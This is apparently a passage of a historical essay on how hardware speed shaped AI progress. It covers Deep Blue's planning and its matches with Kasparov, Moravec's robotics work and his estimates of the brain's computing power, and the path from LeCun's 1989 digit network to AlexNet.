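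In 1988 Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, and performed at grandmaster level over 25 consecutive games. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat it easily in a two-game match in October 1989. The experimental six-processor version used in that match searched more than two million positions per second, but its play disappointed the team. They later returned to two processors because of defects in the new software.

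### Planning for Kasparov

After most of the team moved to IBM, they used Thompson's result to decide how fast their next machine had to be. Hsu and colleagues estimated that Deep Thought was about 350 points weaker than Kasparov. They added 200 points because Kasparov had studied the machine's games and could exploit its habits. At 200 points per ply, closing the gap of 550 points required 2.75 extra plies, which they rounded up to three. Each ply took six times the speed, so the new machine would need

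700,000 × 6³ ≈ 150 million positions per second

C. J. Tan of IBM, whom Neil Thompson and colleagues quote, gave a lower estimate in a 1995 paper. He expected a gain of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling. A tenfold speedup adds about 1.3 plies, so Tan's figure amounts to about 155 points per ply. That is roughly a quarter lower than Ken Thompson's rate, which would give about 260 points for the same speedup.

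This difference affects how large the machine must be. At 200 points per tenfold speedup, gaining 550 points requires a speedup of 10^2.75, or about 560 times, which would take Deep Thought from 700,000 positions per second to nearly 400 million. At Ken Thompson's rate, without rounding up to whole plies, the required speed is just under 100 million positions per second.

Neil Thompson and colleagues consider Tan's figure similar to their own historical estimate of 242 points per tenfold increase. They also ran a stricter test that compared changes in rating with changes in computing power from one observation to the next, to avoid linking the two merely because both rose over time. This test gave a lower estimate of 93 points, with a standard error of 55. The test may understate the effect because it leaves programmers no time to adapt to new hardware, but it shows how uncertain the historical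 estimate is.

The builders had been more optimistic in 1990. In their article, Hsu and colleagues predicted that a machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought would reach a rating of 3,400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. They expected its speed alone to make it a serious challenger, and thought that with other improvements it might win as soon as 1992. Kasparov replied that the very best players could prepare for a machine's special weaknesses.

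### From Deep Thought 2 to Deep Blue

IBM first built an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, with up to 24 processors and completely new software. With 14 processors it searched three to five million positions per second and played about 200 rating points below Kasparov. Campbell and Joseph Hoane kept improving the software, and between 1991 and 1995 the machine rose from average grandmaster strength to a rating of around 2,600.

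For Deep Blue, Hsu designed a chip that contained a move generator, an evaluation function and an alpha-beta search controller. The 1997 version of the machine used 480 of these chips, attached to an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors. The work in a typical 12-ply search went as follows:

1. One of the 30 processors searched the first four plies in software, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand.
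2. All 30 processors searched the next four plies, which multiplied it by about a thousand again.
3. The chips searched the last four plies and then carried out the quiescence search.

Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so together they had a theoretical maximum of about a billion. The sustained speed was about 200 million, because some of the chips' capacity went unused in a parallel search.

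The table converts each increase in speed into plies using the formula from the previous section, with an effective branching factor of 6 and the midpoint of each range.

| Machine | Positions per second | Extra plies over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ChipTest, 1987 | 400,000–500,000 | – |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 700,000–750,000 | 0.3 |
| Deep Thought 2, from 1991 | 3–5 million | 1.0 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 2.2 |

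Much of the last increase came from using more chips at once. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov. Hardware gains in this period therefore came from higher spending as well as progress in chipmaking.

Deep Blue's speed also depends on what is counted. IBM's *Deep Blue* page gives 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second. Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chess chip's work on one position. Matching Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second would therefore take up to 8 trillion instructions per second, about 700 times IBM's figure.

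### The matches as a test of the forecast

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in 1996. The score was even after four games, but Kasparov identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

One can compare the second result with the planning figures. Deep Blue was about 286 times as fast as Deep Thought, enough to search 3.2 plies deeper. The table shows the score out of six that Deep Blue should have achieved if only speed had changed since Deep Thought and Kasparov's strength had stayed the same.

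| Assumed gain from speed | Starting 350 points behind | Starting 550 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points per ply | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 200 points per tenfold speedup | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The actual score of 3.5 falls in the middle of the range and is closest to the forecast from the builders' own plan, with 200 rating points per ply and an allowance for Kasparov's preparation. But six games are too few to distinguish between these forecasts. Hsu calculates a performance rating of about 2,875 for the match and, for the same reason, warns against taking it too seriously. If the lower figure for speed is right, the other improvements had to supply the remaining rating points.

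### What changed besides speed

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list five factors that contributed to Deep Blue's victory. Two of them, the single-chip search engine and the massively parallel system, mainly added speed. The others were search extensions, a complex evaluation function and good use of a database of grandmaster games.

- **Search extensions.** In 1997 the ordinary search reached about 12 plies, but extensions followed forcing lines to about 40. The software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth, so it could be very selective without slowing the machine down.
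- **Evaluation function.** On the chip described in 1995, the evaluation function took up two thirds of the area and the search controller only about 5%. It scored such things as pins, trapped pieces, pawn structure and the safety of the king. Before castling, for instance, it judged how safe the king would be on either side and in the centre, then combined the three scores according to how easy it was to castle.
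- **Opening and endgame data.** The 1995 software took opening moves from a database of 300,000 games and kept those that were common and successful. For positions with five pieces left, it looked up the result in a precomputed database. The chips also stored tables for several simpler endgames.

Hsu originally wanted to see what would happen if a Belle-class machine became a thousand times faster. His priorities changed after the 1996 defeat, when he concluded that speed alone had not been enough because Kasparov could adapt during the match and exploit gaps in the machine's chess knowledge. Levy had similarly beaten Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, even though the two had comparable playing strength.

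For the rematch, the team put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible onto a revised chip and treated speed as secondary. The Hot Chips conference slides on the design list the aim of creating evaluation terms for every known computer weakness. The new chip could detect repeated positions and some that were about to repeat, and it could skip irrelevant moves in the last few plies before the quiescence search. Programmers could change the weight of each positional feature separately, and did so between games. The magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* says that the 1996 version had not allowed such manual changes. It also says that IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full time and later brought in three more grandmasters to guide the work.

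The team knew that further programming could have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, but chose to work on chess knowledge instead. By Tan's figure, the extra speed would have added 60 to 120 rating points. They evidently expected the extra knowledge to help more, at least against Kasparov.

### The same algorithm, only faster?

At its core, Deep Blue's search was the same kind as Belle's. It generated moves by Belle's basic method, searched every move to a minimum depth and passed scores back up the tree as Shannon had proposed. Its controller used a variant of alpha-beta search that only checks whether a position is better or worse than one test value. Hsu considers this variant about as efficient as ordinary alpha-beta, so it simplified the circuit without much reducing the work of searching. Moravec counted Deep Blue among the machines whose performance followed their computing power,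 and the step from Deep Thought to Deep Blue would have been impossible without that power.

It fits the rest of the machine less well. An accidental experiment in early 1997 gives some idea of how much the other parts contributed. A hardware bug slowed a single chess chip to 7–14% of its normal speed, so that it searched about as many positions per second as the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The team played the slowed chip against two leading commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu calculates with about 95% confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger than the programs. Over these and thirty more games, some played with several chips, the chess chips scored 95%.

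Hsu cautions that the ten wins did not measure true playing strength, since the chips repeatedly exploited the same positional weaknesses in their opponents. Still, extra search speed cannot explain the wins, so the chips' advantage must have come largely from how they evaluated positions and which lines they followed.

But this gain also depended on hardware. The personal computer had a 180 MHz processor. If it searched 200,000 positions per second, it had 900 clock cycles for each one. An ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the work the chip did on each position. The elaborate evaluation function came from chess knowledge and programming, but only special hardware could run it at that speed.

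## 1976–1998: machine vision and Moravec's case that hardware sets the pace

Chess programmers could borrow supercomputers or build their own chips, while vision researchers in the same decades mostly shared ordinary laboratory computers. Hans Moravec, who worked on a robot guided by a television camera as a graduate student at Stanford University in the 1970s, came to see this as the main reason for vision researchers' slow progress. Over the next 25 years he argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster machines.

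### The first estimate

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared human vision with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he took each image to have a million points. He assumed that the visual cortex processes ten images per second and applies about a thousand simple operations, such as edge detection, to each, for a total of 10,000 operations per second. A carefully hand-coded PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million-point image, so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered this factor to about 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. His separate estimate for the whole brain, based on how often neurons can change state, gave a factor of about a million.

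Moravec compared AI with early aviation and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He thought researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but had to spend their time looking for ones that needed less computing power, which might not exist. He expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power within about ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) added that his work on vision had convinced him that computers lacked the power AI needed.

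John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false" and doubted that current ideas would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could do everything human vision does to one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the laboratory's newer KL-10 could do it in nine hours. McCarthy argued that if only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision running slowly.

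Moravec gave a partial answer in his 1976 essay, where he predicted that faster machines would help researchers find good methods by letting them test and improve competing ideas. A researcher whose program takes 44 hours per image can run it fewer than 200 times a year.

### The Stanford Cart

Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, was itself an example of vision in slow motion. Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, describes how it crossed a room full of obstacles:

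1. The Cart stopped and slid its camera sideways along a 52 cm track, taking nine pictures.
2. An "interest operator" picked about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture. In each small window, it added up the squared differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels in four directions, and kept the smallest of the four sums. This number is close to zero on a blank wall and also along a straight edge, so the operator favoured corners.
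3. A "correlator" looked for the same patches in the other eight pictures, starting with small, blurred copies and moving to sharper ones.
4. Nearby objects shift more from one picture to the next than distant ones, so the program could calculate each patch's distance. It did this for all 36 pairs of pictures. Correct matches gave similar distances, while wrong ones scattered.
5. The program planned a path around the obstacles, drove the Cart about 75 cm and started again.

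Each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes on the KL-10, a computer of about 1 MIPS, so a 20-metre course took about five hours. Two long indoor runs went almost perfectly, although a low battery and a busy computer ended one early. Outdoors, the Cart hit a cardboard obstacle.

Slowness caused some of the trouble. In the outdoor run, shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the program tended to use their sharp edges as landmarks. The long runs also left Moravec little time for testing, so he left many possible improvements untried.

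Other failures had little to do with speed. The program never missed a chair, but it missed obstacles of plain white cardboard about half the time because they had too few distinctive patches. It also misjudged the Cart's position. Moravec found that the step that discarded bad matches did not use a prediction of the Cart's movement that the program had already calculated. When he added the prediction as one more data point and reran the program on the outdoor pictures, almost all the position errors disappeared.

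Besides a faster processor, better equipment and faster algorithms could shorten the cycle. Capturing pictures took about a third of the time, because faulty equipment spoiled so many that the program took 30 raw images to make one good one. Low-level vision took another third, and mapping, path planning and graphics took the rest. For his next robot, Moravec expected special hardware to speed up the low-level vision nearly a hundredfold, and he had also found faster algorithms for much of the planning.

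### Mapping places instead of objects

Later versions of the Cart's program were faster and more accurate, but they still failed after about 100 metres, when a few wrong matches would happen to agree with one another, pass the program's checks and send the robot the wrong way.

In 1983 Moravec's group, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, found a way around this while working with cheap sonar sensors. A sonar echo gives the distance to an object but only a rough direction, because the beam is 30 degrees wide. The group divided the robot's surroundings into a grid and gave each cell a score for the evidence that something occupied it. According to *Occupancy Grids in 1984*, each echo slightly raised the scores of cells along an arc at the measured distance and strongly lowered the scores of cells between the sensor and the arc. Echoes from other positions then lowered the scores of cells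 on the arc that were actually empty.

In later versions, the score was log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cell is occupied, so the program could combine independent readings by adding their scores. If one reading gives odds of 3 to 1 that a cell is occupied, two such readings give 9 to 1 and three give 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. Several correct readings can therefore outweigh a false one.

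The funding proposal for a later project, Carnegie Mellon University's *Robust Navigation by Probabilistic Volumetric Sensing*, says that robots using two-dimensional grids travelled kilometres between errors, and that these grids needed less computation than the older approach. The new method improved reliability while using less computing power.

Three-dimensional grids hold about a thousand times as much data. In 1992 Moravec planned to run one on a supercomputer, but better data structures and coding made the program 100 times faster than he had expected, fast enough for a 30 MIPS workstation. In *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* (1996), Moravec combined this program with two cameras and a variant of the Cart's interest operator. The resulting map of an office had 4.2 million cells and showed details as small as the curve of a chair's armrests. By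 2003, personal computers commonly reached 1,000 MIPS, which Moravec judged enough to guide a robot at a slow walk (*Robots, After All*, 2003).

| Program | Processor | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cart, 1979 | 1 MIPS | 10–15 minutes per metre | About 30 points per stop; an error about every 100 metres |
| Two-dimensional grids, 1980s and 1990s | About 50 MIPS by the 1990s | Close to real time | Kilometres between errors |
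| Three-dimensional grid, 1996 | 100 MIPS | Under 5 seconds per pair of pictures | About 2,500 points per pair |
| Three-dimensional grid, 2003 | 1,000 MIPS | Under a second per view | Maps fast enough for a slow walk |

### How much of this was speed?

The Cart's program spent about five minutes on low-level vision for 30 points, or one point every ten seconds. The 1996 program handled 2,500 points in five seconds, or 500 per second, which is 5,000 times the Cart's rate. The processor was 100 times faster, so roughly the other factor of 50 came from software.

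Only part of that factor comes from greater efficiency. The Cart's program checked each point in nine pictures, while the 1996 program used only two and made more mistakes. The later program could tolerate those mistakes because it collected its evidence in a grid.

On the Cart's computer, the 1996 program would have needed about eight minutes for each pair of pictures, no slower than the Cart was. But it needed up to 16 megabytes of memory, and the Cart's computer had half a megabyte. In processing speed, at least, there was some hardware overhang in 1979, meaning that better algorithms could have got much more out of the same machine.

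Faster computers also changed which methods worked best. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) observed that carefully hand-written programs did best at 1 MIPS, but programs at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable parameters that automatic learning set them better than a programmer could. In one corridor, for example, smooth walls reflected sonar beams away, which made most distance readings too long. A grid program with hand-set parameters failed there, but one that had learned its parameters from data produced a good map.

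### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The 1998 paper extends this history to machine vision in general. At 1 MIPS, programs could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS they could track a complex grey patch, as guided missiles do, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. Moravec expected 1,000 MIPS to give programs a coarse three-dimensional awareness of space and 10,000 MIPS to let them find objects in clutter. Programs had already found such objects at 10 MIPS, but took about an hour, which would be about four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. The list does not isolate the effect of speed, because the programs on faster machines were also newer.

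Moravec used slow hardware to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. As funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, laboratories replaced computers costing millions of dollars with $10,000 workstations of about the same speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

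The long standstill in computing power held back machine vision most. At 1 MIPS, a single image filled the computer's memory, and serious analysis took hours. But reasoning programs reached modest human levels on the same machines, so many researchers saw no need for faster hardware.

Chess was the main visible exception. Matches between people and machines brought so much publicity that companies such as IBM, Control Data and Cray lent their best computers or paid for special ones. Chess programmers therefore had much faster machines than most other AI researchers, and their programs improved steadily. The comparison with the rest of AI is rough, because chess also has fixed rules and a clear measure of success, which made progress easier.

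Soon after the argument appeared, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asking whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available. If it was the typical one, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each. Their computing power doubles every year, so each reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the same money went to only ten researchers, each would get there in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. In this model, progress therefore depends on the number of people looking for ideas as well as on computing power.

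Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields where speed obviously mattered. Many researchers had avoided these fields and chosen problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge, and there was no reason for progress on those problems to follow computer speed. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as knowledge. He admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly faster machines, but he still thought computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time.

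### From the retina to the brain

To estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and vision programs perform similar operations. The retina detects edges or movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec estimated that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would need 1,000 MIPS to match the retina.

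The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If all of it does as much work for its size, then matching it takes

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec's estimate is sensitive to its inputs. In 2003 he wrote that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, and using 300 would triple the result. He called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". The total was also about a hundred times his 1976 figure of a million computers running at roughly 1 MIPS each.

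In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised. Counted by neurons instead of volume, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be too low, but by Moravec's method this ratio would reduce it to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg's own estimate, based on the number of signals passing between groups of neurons, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons because two small neurons can evolve in place of a large one. He agreed that the retina is untypical and accepted that his figure could be too high or too low.

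The question remains open. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

### Chess as a check

Moravec used Deep Blue to test his estimate of the brain's computing power. He estimated that an ordinary chess program used 16,000 instructions for each position. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second, this comes to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brain's power to chess, so he concluded that the match supported his figure for the brain.

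This is a weak test, since nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and 1/300 might have seemed just as plausible. Hsu's upper figure of 40,000 instructions per position would change the fraction to about 1/12. The result also depends on the software, because a better program could have played equally well while examining fewer positions.

Moravec also charted the ratings of the best chess programs, which rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. In *Agony to ecstasy*, Moravec (1998) attributes the rise to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences examined.

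The ten-million-fold increase in speed amounts to seven tenfold increases. If each added 242 points, the historical estimate by Neil Thompson and colleagues, speed would explain about 1,700 of the 1,900 points gained. If each added 93, their stricter estimate, it would explain only about 650. The higher estimate includes some of the effect of software improvements made in the same years, so Moravec's chart cannot show that speed mattered most.

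### The missing program and the forecast for the 2020s

McCarthy's objection that fast enough hardware would still need the right program remained, and Moravec returned to it in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). He granted that existing computers might seem powerful enough for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of possible interpretations of that data.

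He also conceded that the hardware requirement depends on the program. He based his estimate of 100 million MIPS on efficient code that replaces a few hundred neurons at a time, as an edge detector does. Simulating every neuron might take far more computing power but less insight into how the brain works. A more abstract program might need less power but be extremely hard to invent.

Moravec pushed back his forecasts for human-level machines over time. In his 1976 essay, he suggested about 1986. In 1988 he predicted 2010, according to the wiki page *Hans Moravec*. In his 1998 paper, he expected suitable hardware in the 2020s, with 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

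The last hardware forecast was fairly accurate. By 2020 a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform up to 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, according to Open Philanthropy. If each operation counts as one instruction, that is 100 million MIPS. But the price was ten times the $1,000 Moravec had in mind, and such processors reach this speed only on certain kinds of calculation.

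In 2003 Moravec thought robots with just 10,000 MIPS might do almost any simple chore by 2020. Processors that fast were common by then, but no such robots were on sale. He had also expected machines to master perception and movement first and abstract reasoning last. Instead, during the 2020s, AI programs reached expert level in much written work before household robots could do most ordinary chores.

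The estimate of 100 million MIPS covers only running a finished program. Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots and then copy the results. A robot of 100 million MIPS would therefore need a training computer that runs 10^17 instructions per second, about a quarter of the 2020 speed of Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion.

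## 1989–2012: convolutional networks and the arrival of graphics processors

Moravec had observed that faster computers favoured programs that learn their own parameters. The most successful vision programs of this kind were convolutional networks. Like older programs, they pass small filters over an image, but they learn the filters' weights from labelled examples. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. Most vision researchers ignored the method until 2012, when a far larger network trained on graphics processors won a major contest. New techniques and much larger datasets also arrived in those 23 years, so faster hardware alone does not explain the improvement.

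### From pixels to a category

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, describes the usual sequence:

1. Each filter in the first layer passes over the image and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly each place matches the filter. One map might respond to vertical edges and another to horizontal ones.
2. The network applies an activation function to every number, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without this step, a stack of filters would do no more than a single larger filter could.
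3. Pooling shrinks each map, for example by keeping only the largest number in every two-by-two block. Small shifts in a feature's position then make little difference.
4. Filters in the next layer combine several maps, so they can respond to larger patterns such as corners and curves. More layers may follow.
5. The last layer has one output for each category, and the highest output is the network's answer.

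The weights start as random numbers. For each training image, the program calculates the error between its outputs and the correct answer. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y shows how this works. Leaving out the activation function, let

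h = w₁x, y = w₂h and error E = ½(y − t)²

where t is the correct answer. If x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4, the output is 0.2. If t = 1, the output is 0.8 too low, and the chain rule of calculus gives

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) × h = −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × x = −0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.32

Subtracting a tenth of each slope changes the weights to w₂ = 0.44 and w₁ = 0.532, and the output rises to 0.234. Both slopes contain the factor y − t, so the program calculates it once at the output and passes it back. In the same way, one backward pass through a large network gives the slopes for all its weights. Each weight in a filter acts at many positions, so the program adds up its slopes from all those positions.

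### The work in one layer

The number of multiplications in a convolutional layer is

width of map × height of map × number of filters × weights per filter

The first layer of LeCun's 1989 network had 12 filters, each five by five pixels. They moved across a 16-by-16 image two pixels at a time, so each produced an eight-by-eight map. The 12 maps had 768 units in total, and each unit had 25 inputs plus an adjustable constant, making 19,968 connections (768 × 26). Each connection takes about one multiplication and one addition.

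All 64 units in a map share the same 25 weights, so the layer had only 1,068 adjustable parameters (300 filter weights and 768 constants). If every unit had been connected to every pixel, without shared weights, the layer would have had 197,376 connections, each with its own parameter. Sharing weights and connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image cut the work tenfold and the number of parameters 185-fold.

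| Layer | Units | Connections | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second convolution | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Fully connected | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

The two convolutional layers performed 91% of the computation with 38% of the parameters. Training takes more computation than recognition. Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 12*, counts about three multiply-additions per connection for each training image, including the backward pass.

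### The 1989 digit reader

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network on 7,291 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and tested it on another 2,007. After 23 passes through the training set, which took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, the network misread 10 training digits and 102 test digits, a test error rate of 5.0%.

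*Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues) describes the group's previous digit reader, which combined neural networks with classical techniques. Its first stages used filters that the researchers had laboriously designed by hand. The new network learned its filters and performed slightly better.

The convolutional network's layout still contained human knowledge about images. LeCun and colleagues also tried a fully connected network with 10,690 parameters, about as many as the convolutional one, and it misread 8.1% of the test digits. But the convolutional network did about six times as much calculation per image, because it used each filter weight many times. This let it use more computing power without many more parameters, which would have required more training data.

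*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a later version with fewer parameters (2,578) but more connections (98,442). Like the earlier network, it took about three days to train, though on a newer Sun workstation. Its error rate was 3.4% on a test set that included printed digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, so the rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6%, only slightly better than before.

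By these figures, training the first network took about 33 billion multiply-additions, or some 125,000 per second over three days. Running the trained network was much easier, and a commercial signal-processing chip in a personal computer could use it to classify more than 30 digits per second.

### Why interest faded

By the late 1990s, a convolutional system from LeCun's team read 10–20% of all US bank cheques. Yet machine-learning researchers had largely lost interest in neural networks by the mid-1990s. LeCun blames slow computers, a shortage of large labelled datasets, the effort of writing neural-network software and many institutions' reluctance to share their code. A typical workstation performed about 10 million arithmetic operations per second, and training even a simple digit reader could take weeks.

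ANNA, a special-purpose chip from Bell Laboratories, ran a convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstations and came close to commercial use, but developers chose software on standard signal processors instead. LeCun concludes that the performance of a whole system matters more than a chip's raw speed, and that earlier neural-network hardware failed partly because it was inflexible. Deep Blue's designers could justify building chips for one algorithm because they had a single well-defined task, while neural-network researchers were still changing their designs.

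### Old networks on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) draw images by doing the same calculation for many pixels at once. Neural networks suit them because the units in a layer can do their calculations independently, unlike the branches of an alpha-beta search.

Until 2007, researchers had to rewrite their algorithms as graphics operations to use a GPU. That year the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used CUDA to test whether old methods needed only more computing power. They trained fully connected networks, without convolution, by standard backpropagation on a GTX 280 graphics card, which did the main calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

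They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best network beat the previous record error rate of 0.39%, set with a more complex method. Training it at a fortieth of the speed would have taken over six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

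The experiment's lead over the previous record was only four digits out of 10,000, which could be chance. The networks also relied on a newer technique, from 2003. Before every pass, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped the training digits, so a network hardly ever trained on the same image twice. This nearly unlimited supply of examples kept a network with millions of weights from simply memorising the training set. The nine-layer network took almost as long to train as the best one but made a quarter more mistakes, so the network's shape mattered as well as computing power.

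The following year, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained convolutional networks on GPUs in days instead of months. Moving to a newer card was enough to make their program two to three times faster. The error rate on MNIST was again 0.35%. On NORB, a set of stereo images of toy-like objects, they kept the network's learned layers the same and reduced the average error from 7.86% to 4.71% by shifting the training images slightly, and to 2.53% by also adding fixed, hand-designed contrast filters. Together, these two changes removed two thirds of the errors and less than doubled the time per training pass.

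Convolutional networks on GPUs were setting records before the contest that made them famous. In 2011, an ensemble of them won a contest in reading traffic signs with an error rate of 0.56%, half that of the human test subjects, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its 2012 contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million examples for training. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses.

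The winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest came from the University of Toronto and became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who wrote its GPU code. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which Cireşan's group had also used. The contest entry averaged several networks and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

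AlexNet's second layer had 256 filters with 1,200 weights each, applied at 27 × 27 positions. This required 224 million multiplications per image, about 3,500 times as many as the whole 1989 network. All of AlexNet's layers together required about 700 million multiplications per image, and training, with 90 passes through the training set, required roughly 2 × 10^17 multiply-additions. At the speed of LeCun's 1989 training run, training AlexNet would have taken more than 50,000 years.

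| | LeCun's network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Main operation | Convolution with learned filters | The same |
| Training method | Backpropagation | The same |
| Activation function | Hyperbolic tangent | Zero for negative inputs, unchanged for positive ones |
| Main protection against memorising | Few parameters | Dropout and altered copies of images |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
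| Training time | 3 days on a workstation | 5–6 days on two GPUs |

The new activation function, called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, made deep networks easier to train. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is close to zero for large inputs. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at each layer, so a slope of 0.1 in five successive layers would reduce the signal to a hundred-thousandth of its size. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for any positive input. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that ReLUs reached the same training error about six times as fast as hyperbolic tangents, which sped up training as much as a computer six times faster would have.

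Dropout switches off a random selection of units for each training image. In AlexNet, it switched off half the units in two of the large fully connected layers. Because no unit can depend on particular other units being active, the network is less likely to memorise its examples. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, which was practical because the hardware was fast. AlexNet needed it because 60 million parameters were too many to train without overfitting, even with 1.2 million images.

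### LeCun's explanation

In a 2013 email that Grace reprints, LeCun described the winning method as "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He attributed its success to a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", which let the team train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying tricks and settings.

This only partly supports the case for hardware, because efficient code is a software gain, as it is in chess. The eight months of experiments also produced better software, but fast hardware made those experiments possible, as Moravec had predicted in 1976. In a broader account from 2019, LeCun attributed the revival of neural networks to improved methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and open-source software. He also noted that groups at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere had run convolutional networks on GPUs before Krizhevsky did.

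### Rebuilding the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's first network to see how much 33 years of research could improve it. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same numbers of training and test images as the original. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapted the exercise for teaching.

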